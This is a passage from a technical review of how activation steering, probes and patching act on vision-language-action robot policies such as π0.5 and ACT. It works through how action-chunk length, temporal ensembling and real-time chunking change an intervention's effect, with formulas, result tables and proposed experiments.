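Buurmeijer and colleagues use a probe to decide how much to change the activations. Their probe reads only the vision-language part of the model. It takes the average $\bar x$ over all the tokens there and estimates a quantity $\xi$ from it:

$$\hat\xi = W\cdot\bar x + b.$$

For policies that output action chunks, the probe was trained to predict the average action over the chunk. A chunk that raises the hand for 25 steps and then lowers it by the same amount over the next 25 has an average vertical command of zero, as does a chunk in which the hand stays still. Using these averages as targets therefore does not train a probe to distinguish the two.

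The probes predicted the hand's present position with $R^2$ values between 0.81 and 1.00, but were clearly worse at predicting actions. Their scores for actions were also about a third lower on DROID, a large set of real robot recordings, than on simulated data, while their scores for positions hardly changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues suggest that policies trained on varied human demonstrations may represent actions less regularly, and that real action data are noisier.

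Their controller leaves the activations alone as long as the estimate lies within a chosen range. If the estimate is below the lower limit $\xi_{\min}$, it adds

$$u = (\xi_{\min} - \hat\xi)\,\frac{W}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

to every token. If the estimate is 0.12, the limit is 0.20 and $\lVert W\rVert^2$ is 4, then $u$ is $0.02\,W$, which raises the estimate by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, exactly to the limit.

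Adding the same vector everywhere is the smallest change that shifts the average by $u$. Let $\delta_i$ be the change to token $i$, and write it as $\delta_i = u + e_i$. The changes must average $u$ over the $N$ tokens, so the $e_i$ add up to zero. The total squared size is then

$$\sum_i \lVert\delta_i\rVert^2 = N\lVert u\rVert^2 + 2u\cdot\sum_i e_i + \sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2 = N\lVert u\rVert^2 + \sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2.$$

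This is smallest when every $e_i$ is zero, which means that every token receives $u$.

The same proof shows why the method ignores offset. Only the terms $e_i$ differ between tokens, and the smallest solution sets them all to zero, so every token changes by the same amount. Suppose someone applied the method to π0.5's 50 action tokens to shift their average by 0.1 along some direction. Adding 0.1 to every token has a squared size of 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Adding 5 to token 30 alone gives the same average but a squared size of 25, fifty times as much. The method would therefore never select an edit aimed at one moment, even if token 30 were the only one that mattered. "Smallest" refers to the size of the change in the activations, and a small change spread over many tokens could disturb the robot's behaviour more than a large one on a single token.

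In the experiments, the tokens represent images and words, which have no offset. Buurmeijer and colleagues measured how changing these tokens affected the average command and, in longer trials, the robot's behaviour over a whole episode.

One of those trials, run in simulation, required π0.5 to lift an object either at most 10 centimetres or at least 20 while carrying it. The controller reportedly kept the robot within the limits much more often than the unmodified policy did, while task success stayed high. Simply clipping the robot's commands also worked well. Drawing up to 100 chunks at each query and choosing one that satisfied the limit succeeded in fewer than 10% of episodes. This method took almost seven times as long to compute as the ordinary policy, whereas the controller added about 1% to the policy's computing time.

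The other trials tested which part of an object the robot grasped and which object it chose. The table compares the controller against changing the instruction and against the neuron method of Häon and colleagues. The wine bottle task was run in simulation, with 100 trials, and the other tasks used a physical arm, with 50 trials for each method.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified π0.5 | Changed instruction | Neuron method | Controller |
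|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the wine bottle at its base | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Grasp the mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Choose the banana over the metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Choose the glass over the plastic bowl | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

These effects on the robot's behavior are large despite the averaging. A choice between a fork and a banana concerns the whole movement, so the method doesn't need to single out a moment. Buurmeijer and colleagues also point out that a grasp may not be predictable early in an episode and that a later intervention can't undo a choice the robot has already made. Switching the controller on for only part of an episode would show at what point in the episode the choice becomes fixed.

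### Changing the goal at a few tokens

Some experiments select particular tokens. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then added a single direction to only the instruction tokens in one early layer of the vision-language model. This restored the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 for the true instruction, 12 for the filler alone, and 6 for a random direction of the same size. In SmolVLA, adding a single direction never worked, but adding a different vector at each instruction token succeeded in 26 of 50 episodes. So an edit can depend on a word's position even though no word corresponds to a future timestep.

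*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) goes further and compares three places in a model called MolmoAct2. Its features are small subspaces, in this case with three dimensions, where an SAE has single directions. A quantity such as the position of the hand varies in several dimensions at once, and an SAE tends to split it among many features. In the new method, the reconstruction of an activation is

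$$\hat x = \sum_g z_g D_g,$$

where $z_g$ is a list of three numbers and $D_g$ contains the three directions of feature $g$. All three numbers are zero when the feature is inactive.

The test scene has two objects at opposite ends of a table. The instruction names one, and the researchers look for the fewest features that send the arm to the other object. They treat the effect of replacing the full activations as 100%.

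| Tokens edited | Role | Features needed, new method | Effect | Features needed, SAE | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The noun in the instruction, layer 3 | What to look for | 2.2 | 84% | 3.5 | 82% |
| 63 image tokens, layer 7 | Where the objects appear | 20.4 | 85% | 36.3 | 97% |
| One "action-readout" token, layer 23 | Where the arm should go | 1.0 | 99.7% | 1.0 | 98% |

The last row comes close to an experiment on timing because a single token controls where the arm goes. But that token serves the chunk as a whole, and the researchers measured only the predicted position at the end of the chunk. They scored it with

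$$R = 100\,\frac{\Delta_{\text{steer}}\cdot\Delta_{\text{patch}}}{\lVert\Delta_{\text{patch}}\rVert^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the shift of that end position when they edit the features, and $\Delta_{\text{patch}}$ the shift when they replace the complete activations. If replacing the activations moves the end of the chunk 10 centimetres to the left, an edit that moves it there in the first five actions scores 100%. So does one that leaves the arm still until the last five. Even an edit that also moves the end 5 centimetres forward scores 100%, because the formula counts only movement in the expected direction.

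The noun edit also worked on a physical robot. The researchers applied it throughout entire episodes, with the objects and the basket in new positions. In 60 trials, the robot always went for the substituted object and placed it in the basket 93% of the time, compared with 88% and 75% for SAE features. They didn't test the edits to the image tokens or the readout token this way, since those edits would have to change with the scene.

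They also used a feature to change the training data instead of the activations. One feature in π0.5 is active while the robot recovers from a failed grasp. They fine-tuned a new policy without the training signal from any 16-action chunk that overlapped such a moment, about 1.4% of the total. When a person closed the gripper too early, this policy took 12.9 seconds on average to reopen it, compared with 3.1 seconds for ordinary training and 4.3 seconds when they removed random chunks. (The paper's text gives 14.3 and 1.9 seconds from fewer trials.) They again treated the chunk as a unit, so a recovery at its last action removed the training signal for all 16.

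### Steering a plan or steering the actions

Where a decision is easiest to change may depend on whether the network has a separate place for it. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as a Distribution*, gave π0 such a place. A small added network draws a plan $z$, a short list of numbers that represents a decision such as which of two cubes to grasp. The plan enters the policy as eight extra tokens alongside the image and instruction. To steer it, they trained a classifier $q$ to recognise the requested choice $y$ in a half-finished plan, then adjusted each step of the plan's generation:

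$$v_{\text{guided}} = v + w\,\nabla_{z}\log q(y\mid z).$$

The number $w$ sets the steering strength. When the demonstrations for both cubes were identical, the robot chose the requested cube 48% of the time without steering and 94% of the time with it.

Cercola and colleagues then applied the same kind of guidance to the action chunk of a version of π0 without plan tokens, trained on the same task. They found no reliable improvement, and at higher strengths the robot followed the request less often. They explain that the decision is explicit in a plan but spread over many joints and timesteps in a chunk. Jeong and colleagues did steer OpenVLA-OFT through its action head, but they moved a gripper or a mug by millimetres. Adjusting a movement already under way seems easier than replacing one decision with another.

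Neither half of the comparison provides a result for each timestep, because the plan tokens have no offset and Cercola and colleagues measured which cube the robot chose. The gradient used to guide the action chunk could have provided part of such a result, since it has a separate component for every action. The size of each component would show which offsets the classifier uses to recognise the choice. This would describe the movements rather than π0's internal features, but it would indicate where in the chunk to look for those features.

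They also found that the plan matters more when the observation doesn't already determine the decision. When they changed only the demonstrations, so that the observation revealed less, the effect of selecting a plan rose from 0.19 to 0.65. An intervention may therefore have little effect even when it changes information the policy uses, because the policy could also get that information from the image.

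### A shortcut that fails in π0.5

Patching one activation at a time takes a separate run of the network for each. Attribution patching is a cheaper approximation. It uses the slope of a score $M$ to estimate how much the score would change if the activation $x'$ from another run replaced $x$:

$$M(x') - M(x) \approx (x' - x)\cdot\nabla_x M.$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes the slopes, give an estimate for every layer and token at once.

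*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* compared the estimates with real patching in the action modules of two models, using altered instructions on LIBERO's long tasks. The estimates closely matched the real effects in GR00T N1.7 but not in π0.5. The models differ in several ways, including how the action module receives the instruction, so the comparison doesn't identify the cause of this difference.

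A slope gives a poor estimate of the effect of changing an activation when the response levels off. Suppose the score is $\tanh(x)$, which rises steeply near zero and is almost flat above 2. Changing $x$ from 0 to 3 raises the score by 0.995, but the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimated increase is 3. Changing $x$ from 3 to 0 lowers the score by 0.995, but the estimated decrease is only 0.03 because the curve is nearly flat at 3. An important activation can therefore look irrelevant. The sensitivity tables described earlier have the same limitation.

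The score in this comparison covered the whole chunk, so it gives no separate values for the offsets.

### One position at a time

None of the interventions described above changes a single action token and records the effect at every offset, which is the direct way to find out what each token contributes. For π0.5, the experiment could start from two layouts of the same task. In layout A the gripper should close at offset 10, and in layout B at offset 30. The researcher would then proceed as follows:

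1. Run the policy once on each layout with the same starting noise, and save the activations of all action tokens in every layer and denoising pass.
2. Run layout B again, replacing the activation of token $i$ in one layer with the one saved from layout A, in all ten passes.
3. Record the change in each of the 50 actions, without executing any of them.
4. Repeat this for every token and layer.

Using the same noise is essential because otherwise the replaced token would carry corrections for noise that isn't in the chunk, and the errors of 2 to 4 units that Grant and colleagues measured could hide the effect. If the actions aren't executed, later images and execution delays can't affect the comparison.

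For each layer, the result is a table with one row per token and one column per offset. A useful entry is the share of the full effect that one token accounts for:

$$P_{ih} = \frac{\lVert a^{(i)}_{t+h|t} - a_{t+h|t}\rVert}{\lVert a^{(\text{all})}_{t+h|t} - a_{t+h|t}\rVert}.$$

Here $a$ is the ordinary action in layout B, $a^{(i)}$ is the action after replacing token $i$, and $a^{(\text{all})}$ is the action after replacing all the action tokens in that layer. The ratio means little at offsets where the full replacement barely changes the action, so those offsets should be left out.

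If each token encodes its own timestep, the large values lie on the diagonal. If token 0 encodes the grasp timing for the whole chunk, its row has large values around offsets 10 and 30, where the two plans differ. Replacing a token at the final layer of the last pass can change only that token's action, so any nonzero value off the diagonal in a test restricted to that layer and pass would indicate a mistake in the code.

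Small values everywhere would be harder to interpret because several tokens may carry the same information. Suppose the gripper closes early if at least two of three tokens signal an early closing. Replacing any one of them would change nothing, but replacing two would bring the closing forward. The researcher should therefore also replace groups of neighbouring tokens, and all tokens except one. Later layers may also restore the original plan from the image, which still shows layout B. Patching the image tokens as well would test for this.

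Testing all 18 layers and 50 tokens takes 900 reruns of the action expert for one pair of layouts, and each rerun fills one row of the table. The vision-language model runs only once for each layout. π0 needs 27 milliseconds for its ten passes, so 900 reruns take less than half a minute. Testing each pass separately takes 9,000 reruns, or about four minutes. Attribution patching would need one backward pass for each of the 50 offsets but would cover all tokens and layers, so it would be faster for a model such as GR00T N1.7, where the approximation holds.

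A variation could test whether an activation encodes when an event happens or only that it happens at the current position in the chunk. Suppose the gripper closes at token 10 in layout A. The researcher gives that token and token 20 in layout B the same starting noise, then copies the activation from the first to the second. If the gripper now closes at offset 20, the activation means something like "close at this position". If it closes at offset 10, the activation specifies when the gripper closes, regardless of which token holds it.

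## How chunk length, averaging and replanning change the effect of an intervention

Patching one token and comparing the resulting chunks shows how an edit changes a policy's output. The edit's effect on the robot's motion also depends on how many predicted actions the controller executes, whether it averages overlapping chunks, and whether it makes each new chunk agree with the previous one. The same edit to the same network can therefore change the robot's motion under one controller and barely affect it under another.

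### Which changed actions the robot carries out

Suppose a policy predicts 50 actions and the robot executes 10 before the next query. A feature that affects only offsets 10 to 49 has no direct effect on the robot's motion, because the controller discards those actions.

The effect doesn't simply grow as the robot executes more, either. Take an invented feature that adds 1 millimetre of upward movement to each action at offsets 10 to 19, and suppose a researcher strengthens it at every query:

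| Execution horizon | Changed actions among those executed | Average extra rise per action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 mm |
| 15 | 5 of 15 | 0.33 mm |
| 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.50 mm |
| 25 | 10 of 25 | 0.40 mm |
| 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.20 mm |

A researcher who tested the feature only with an execution horizon of 10 would conclude that it has no effect.

Steering switched on in the middle of a chunk also has no effect until the next query. With 25 actions per query at 50 Hz, if steering is switched on at a random step, the delay averages 12 steps (0.24 seconds) and is at most 24. With 50 actions per query, the delay can be almost a second. Switching steering off has the same delay, because the robot first finishes the steered actions it already has.

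*Learning to Assist* (2026) describes a practical problem of this kind in robots that work alongside people. A policy that should wait for a person's signal may predict that it will soon have to move, and so include the movement in a chunk before the signal arrives. The remedy in that paper is to draw several candidate chunks and favour cautious ones until the person moves, with probabilities proportional to

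$$\pi(A)\,e^{\lambda r(A)},$$

where $\pi(A)$ is the policy's own probability for chunk $A$, $r(A)$ is a score for caution and $\lambda$ sets the strength. This changes which chunk the robot starts, but it can't take back a movement in a chunk that is already running.

### Averaging a hundred predictions

ACT can also query the policy at every step. With 100 actions per chunk, the controller then holds 100 predictions for the present moment, made at 100 different times. Temporal ensembling executes their weighted average,

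$$a_t = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,A_t[i]}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = e^{-m i},$$

where $A_t[i]$ are the predictions for time $t$ in the order in which the policy made them. Zhao and colleagues specify that $w_0$ belongs to the oldest prediction, so the oldest counts most. This is easy to get backwards, because most moving averages favour recent values. Lazzati and colleagues also point out that the usual weights greatly reduce the influence of recent predictions.

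With $m=0.01$, the oldest prediction has weight 1, the newest has weight $e^{-0.99}=0.37$, and all 100 weights add up to 63.5. The newest prediction therefore contributes 0.6% of the executed action and the oldest 1.6%.

We can calculate from this how quickly steering takes effect, assuming that it adds the same amount to the action at every offset and that the policy doesn't react to the robot's altered path. Steering a single query changes the next action by 0.6% of that amount. The steered chunk gains weight as it ages, but its share reaches only 1.6% at the last action it covers, 99 steps later. These shares add up to 100%, so the total change equals that of shifting one action by the full amount, but it is spread over two seconds. Without averaging, and with an execution horizon of 25, the same edit would shift 25 actions by the full amount.

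If the researcher steers every query instead, the share of the full effect after $n$ steered queries is

$$F(n) = \frac{e^{mn}-1}{e^{mH}-1}.$$

| Steered queries | Time at 50 Hz | Share of the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 s | 0.6% |
| 10 | 0.2 s | 6% |
| 25 | 0.5 s | 17% |
| 50 | 1 s | 38% |
| 62 | 1.24 s | 50% |
| 75 | 1.5 s | 65% |
| 100 | 2 s | 100% |

These figures follow from the formula and its assumptions. Nobody has measured them on a robot.

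These settings are still in use. *TACTIC* (Bien, Makowski et al., 2026) trained ACT with touch sensors on four tasks, using chunks of 120 actions and $m=0.01$ on three of them. If the controller queries the policy at every step and runs at 30 Hz, the rate of the recordings, steering would take 77 steps, or 2.6 seconds, to reach half strength. To stop the policy from getting stuck while inserting a USB-C plug, *TACTIC* set $m$ to 0.1. Steering would then take 113 of the 120 steps to reach half strength if the oldest prediction is weighted most, but about seven if the order is reversed. The direction of the weights in the code is therefore worth checking before steering an ensembled policy.

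The assumption of an equal shift at every offset matters a great deal, because temporal ensembling almost erases the effect of a feature tied to one offset but can preserve that of a feature tied to an event. Suppose the edit changes only the action at offset 10. Just one of the 100 predictions averaged at each step is at offset 10, and its share is 0.65%, so the effect stays at 0.65% however long the steering lasts. For an edit at offset 90, the share is 1.4%. If the edit is instead tied to an event, such as the gripper closing at step 130, every steered query that covers step 130 contributes to the same action, and the effect reaches full strength if steering begins 100 queries ahead.

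Averaging can also produce an action that belongs to neither plan. If the original plan reaches for one cube and the steered plan for another, the command after 62 steps is roughly a point between the two cubes. Black and colleagues found that even without steering, temporal ensembling did poorly on 12 simulated tasks with throwing, catching and balancing, including when the network's output was available immediately. They attribute this to the fact that an average of valid actions is not always valid.

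### Making a new chunk agree with the last one

Black and colleagues proposed a different way to join chunks, called real-time chunking, to handle the delay when a large network takes time to run while the robot keeps moving. In their tests of π0.5, which used chunks of 50 actions lasting 20 milliseconds each, a new chunk arrived about six steps after the image it was based on. During those steps the robot kept carrying out actions from the old chunk, and the new chunk might follow a different plan.

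Real-time chunking therefore builds each new chunk around what remains of the old one. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (2026) gives useful names to the parts of the new chunk:

- The committed prefix contains the first $d$ actions, which the robot will carry out from the old chunk while the network runs. The method holds them at their old values.
- In the soft-conditioning window, the old chunk also has predictions, but the robot hasn't executed them yet. The method pulls the new actions towards them.
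- The free tail lies beyond the end of the old chunk, so there is nothing to match.

The pull is a correction to every denoising step. For the action at offset $i$, it is driven by

$$W_i\,(Y_i - \hat A_i),$$

where $Y_i$ is the old chunk's action for the same moment and $\hat A_i$ is the current estimate of the new one. The weight $W_i$ is 1 in the committed prefix and 0 in the free tail. In between, it is

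$$W_i = c_i\,\frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}, \qquad c_i = \frac{H-s-i}{H-s-d+1}.$$

If steering moves $\hat A_i$ away from $Y_i$, the correction pushes it back, and a larger shift meets a larger correction.

We can roughly estimate how much of the steering effect remains by treating each finished action as a mixture of the old plan, with weight $W_i$, and the new plan, with weight $1-W_i$. The estimate is rough because the real correction has a capped strength and also spreads between offsets. With $H=50$, $d=6$ and an execution horizon of 25, the robot executes offsets 6 to 30 of each chunk.

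| Offset in the first steered chunk | Share of the old plan | Share of the steering that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 49% | 51% |
| 15 | 19% | 81% |
| 20 | 4% | 96% |
| 25–30 | 0% | 100% |

The first steered chunk delivers 79% of the shift, averaged over the 25 executed actions. The second delivers all of it, because the plan it has to match is already steered. The effect reaches half strength about ten steps after the first steered query begins, so real-time chunking delays a small, uniform shift much less than temporal ensembling does. When steering stops, the influence of the old steered plan fades in the same gradual way.

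An edit meant to change the robot's plan could be much less effective. Black and colleagues introduced the soft window because matching only the committed prefix sometimes let the new chunk switch strategies. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in the LeHome Challenge, lists "mode stickiness", the policy's tendency to stay with the behaviour it has already begun, among the benefits of a similar method. That method also uses the correlations between actions to extend the pull to the rest of the chunk. At every query, these methods might largely cancel a steering vector meant to redirect the arm from one cube to the other. Neither paper tested this.

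Real-time chunking is an exception to the rule that discarded actions have no effect. In the example above, the robot never executes the actions at offsets 31 to 49, but they become the targets for offsets 6 to 24 of the next chunk, where the action from offset 31 has a weight of 0.88. A feature that affects only those late offsets can therefore still change the robot's motion one query later.

On a physical two-armed robot, Black and colleagues compared the methods over six tasks and 480 episodes. Real-time chunking kept its speed and success when they added 100 or 200 milliseconds of delay. At those delays, temporal ensembling made the arms oscillate strongly enough to trigger the robot's protective stop. However, real-time chunking raised the model's computing time from 76 to 97 milliseconds. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) avoids this increase by adapting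 the policy during training.

### Longer training and longer execution

"A longer chunk" can mean that the policy learned to predict more actions, or that the robot executes more of the same prediction. Only a change in training can alter the features, because only training changes the network's weights. Given the same image, instruction and starting noise, a policy computes the same activations whether the robot executes 10 actions or 50, and whether or not the controller averages them. These choices will lead the robot to different situations, so a feature may be active more or less often over an episode, but its meaning stays the same. Real-time chunking is a partial exception because it changes the action expert's activations, though not the weights, by altering the half-finished chunk that enters each denoising pass.

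In the early ACT experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate policy for each chunk length and executed every chunk in full, without averaging, so training and execution varied together. Success rose steeply up to chunks of 100, then dipped slightly at 200 and 400, where the robot was running almost without feedback. When they compared the best results with and without temporal ensembling, averaging added 3.3 points to ACT and 4 points to a simpler network, but made a third method, VINN, worse. They suggest that averaging mainly smooths out prediction errors, which VINN doesn't make because it copies actions from the demonstrations.

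In *PACE*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) varied prediction length and execution horizon separately. They trained versions of π0.5 to predict chunks of 10 to 50 actions and tested each version with several execution horizons on six RoboTwin tasks. The table shows the success rates.

| Actions executed | Trained on 10 | Trained on 20 | Trained on 30 | Trained on 40 | Trained on 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
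| 10 | 57.2% | 68.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% |
| 20 | – | 68.7% | 72.6% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| 30 | – | – | 70.2% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| 40 | – | – | – | 70.1% | 73.4% |

In the table, only the training changes along a row, and only the execution changes down a column. A robot that executes 10 actions gains 20.7 points if its policy learned to predict 50 actions instead of 10, even though it discards the other 40. The policy trained to predict 50 loses 4.5 points when the robot executes 40 actions instead of 10. The first entry in each row is the result for executing whole chunks, as in the ACT experiment. These results are 57.2%, 68.7%, 70.2% and 70.1%. They level off because the gain from training on longer chunks and the loss from executing more actions before replanning eventually cancel.

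Nie and colleagues think that a longer target teaches the network how a motion unfolds, and that the early actions benefit because the network generates them together with the later ones. If so, the features would change, but they didn't examine activations. The implicit ensembling that Lazzati and colleagues propose is another possible explanation. In their tests, an ensemble of policies with randomised delays did about as well as chunking in every setting. In either case, a feature found in a policy trained on 10-action chunks may not exist in one trained on 50-action chunks.

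Training can also give the network an explicit signal about timing. *When to Switch* found that prediction errors within a chunk spike at transitions between parts of a movement, such as from approaching to grasping, and that the spikes grow with chunk length. Its remedy, RACE, first runs a single denoising pass and reads the final activation of every action token. From these activations and the vision-language features, a small added network scores how close each offset is to a transition. The policy then restarts denoising from the same noise, and each layer of the action expert adjusts each token according to its score. The error in the scores also trains the action expert, which encourages its features to represent upcoming transitions.

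On a real robot, RACE made it possible to use chunks four times as long, with higher success than ordinary fine-tuning at that length and about a fifth of the idle time. A researcher could also use RACE to test timing directly, by moving the peak of the scores from offset 10 to offset 15 and checking whether the grasp moves by five steps.

### Where the queries fall

Changing only the execution horizon can affect success considerably. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Action Chunking at Inference-time for Vision-Language-Action Models*, did this with one trained GR00T N1.5 for each benchmark, always predicting 16 actions:

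| Actions executed | RoboCasa kitchen tasks | LIBERO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 47.0% | 90.2% |
| 4 | 56.2% | 92.6% |
| 8 | 61.2% | 94.7% |
| 12 | 60.2% | 94.2% |
| 16 | 59.7% | 94.1% |
| Adaptive | 62.0% | 95.0% |

The adaptive version samples several chunks from the same observation and uses entropy to measure how much they disagree at each offset. For each $h$, it averages the entropy over the first $h$ actions, then picks the $h$ just before the largest increase in that average. If the averages for one to five actions were 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 2.0 and 2.1, the robot would execute three actions, provided they contained enough movement. The gain over the best fixed horizon is less than a point on both benchmarks.

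Nie and colleagues use the predicted motion instead. Arms tend to slow down at contacts and grasps, so their rule stops executing the chunk at the first pronounced dip in speed. It reached a 64.2% success rate on 50 RoboTwin tasks, against 57.8% for the best of three fixed horizons, 59.1% for the entropy rule and 59.0% for Wang and colleagues' attention rule. The effect of a fixed horizon can be irregular. On the Click Bell task, success peaked at about six actions per query, was almost 40 points lower around 25, and peaked again near 35.

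With rules like these, an intervention can change the query schedule as well as the actions. The speed rule accepts a dip only if it is deeper than a threshold. If a "slow" feature halved all the speeds in a chunk, every dip would be half as deep, and some would no longer meet the threshold. The robot would then execute more of the chunk before querying the model again. Steering that makes the sampled chunks more alike could also change where the entropy rule stops execution. A fair comparison would record the query schedule of the unsteered run and use it for the steered one.

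The timing of queries may matter even when the horizon stays the same. In *Continue or Replan?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had the LingBot-VLA policy execute only part of its first chunk and then all 50 actions of every later one. Changing the length of that first part shifted every later query by the same number of steps. They tried all 50 possible shifts on each of 50 RoboTwin tasks. Averaged across tasks, the best shift for each task scored 93.65%, the worst 82.50% and the original schedule 88.52%.

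Some of this gap must be luck, because Xu, Liu and colleagues picked the best and worst shifts after seeing the results. If each of 50 shifts had a true success rate of 88.5% and was tested in 100 trials, the best and worst would typically differ by about 14 points by chance alone. Their learned rule is better evidence because it sets the stopping point before the outcome is known. A small network estimates the probability of continuing at each candidate stopping point. If the first three estimates are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the robot stops at the third point with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.36. The rule raised average success from 89.88% to 93.94% without changing the policy. On a real robot, success at hanging up a mug rose from 44% to 84%.

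### Moving objects

A longer execution horizon should do more harm when objects move by themselves. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a VLA Reactive?*, tested π0.5 on such tasks, including picking a cube from a conveyor belt. In simulation, the best prediction horizon was about one second (25 steps at 25 Hz on one benchmark and 30 steps at 30 Hz on another). Nie and colleagues tested tasks where objects mostly stay put and found no such limit up to 50 actions. Li and colleagues attribute their result to the robot following a plan for an object that has since moved. That problem comes from executing a long chunk rather than from learning to predict one, so their comparison may combine the two effects.

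A further experiment varied the execution horizon of fixed policies. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning, the policy did best when it executed five actions per query, and after 5,000 steps, 15. The second policy hardly moves at the start of each chunk. When it replans too soon, it sees almost the same scene, predicts the same slow start and never gets past it. Steering such a policy could look ineffective at a short horizon only because the robot never reaches the part of the chunk where it would move.

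The entropy rule never beat the best fixed horizon on the conveyor. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty is the wrong signal because a policy may be confident even when the object is about to move away. Sampling many chunks also increased the delay before a new action was available from about 0.14 to 0.29 seconds.

In the same study, the demonstrations ran at 20 Hz, but on the fast belt every method did better when the robot carried out its actions at 30 Hz. One method improved from 13% to 93%, although each figure comes from only 15 trials. At 30 Hz, offset 10 is a third of a second ahead instead of half a second, so the features of an unchanged policy can refer to a different moment in real time.

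### Showing the plan to a person

A person supervising the machine can also use a chunk as a forecast of its actions. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (Hirota, Sane and Paleja, 2026) develops this idea for small decision trees that control simulated vehicles, a pendulum and a lunar lander. Each tree outputs ten actions, so a person can see both the planned actions and the conditions that led to them.

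How well the displayed plan matches the behaviour depends on the averaging. In one version, the agent executes a weighted average of the actions its last ten chunks predicted for the current timestep. The newest prediction gets the most weight, whereas ACT gives the most to the oldest. At the usual setting, the newest prediction supplies 26% of the action. Giving old predictions more weight makes the agent stick more closely to the plan it has shown, but react more slowly. In a lander task with wind and random disturbances, the average score fell from 231.2 with the least weight on old predictions to 143.6 with equal weights.

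With ACT's weights, displaying the newest chunk would reveal little about the next action, because that chunk supplies only 0.6% of it. The stored predictions from earlier queries are more informative. By the formula above, they already make up 83% of the total weight for the action 25 steps ahead.

In the other version, the agent executes only the first action of each chunk, and the other nine are trained to predict its later actions. An edit that changed only those nine would change the plan a person sees but not the agent's behaviour.

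Hirota and colleagues also simulated the displayed plans to predict whether the lander would crash. In the 96 runs with a prediction, the method predicted 15 of 17 crashes, typically about seven steps ahead, but raised 29 false alarms in the 79 successful runs. They suggest that seeing the plan makes people more confident and helps them decide when to intervene, but this is untested because all their experiments are simulations without human readers.

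### Steering under different schedules

Few experiments combine steering with any of these changes. *SteerAct* (2026) comes closest to steering that varies over time. It uses features from a sparse autoencoder, compares the current episode with successful and failed ones, and sets a new steering strength $\alpha_t$ at each query. Within a query, it adds the same vector at the same strength to every targeted token, so the steering can change between queries but isn't aimed at a single action within a chunk.

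Li and colleagues steered π0.5 without editing its activations. They trained a small network to choose the starting noise from which the unchanged model generates its chunk. With the execution horizon fixed at 10, this raised the 1,000-step fine-tuned policy's average over nine conveyor conditions to between 64% and 69%. The same policy reached 71% without steering when the execution horizon was 5. A steering method can therefore appear valuable partly because it was tested with a poor execution schedule.

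The masking experiment by Wang and colleagues compares one intervention at two chunk lengths. The drops were larger with 50-action chunks, which is evidence that chunk length can change how important an input appears. The experiment doesn't establish whether the difference comes from the features or from the longer execution.

A cleaner experiment would use one trained policy and one edit, and change only the execution horizon. Starting from the same layouts, a researcher could apply the edit at every query, have the robot execute 5, 10, 15, 25 or 50 actions per query, and compare each run with an unsteered one on the same schedule. If the edit shifts all offsets equally, the change per executed action should be about the same at every horizon. If the robot behaves normally with 10 actions per query and differently with 15, the edit must act between offsets 10 and 14. Repeating the test with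 temporal ensembling would check the calculation above that the effect builds up slowly, taking 62 steps to reach half strength.
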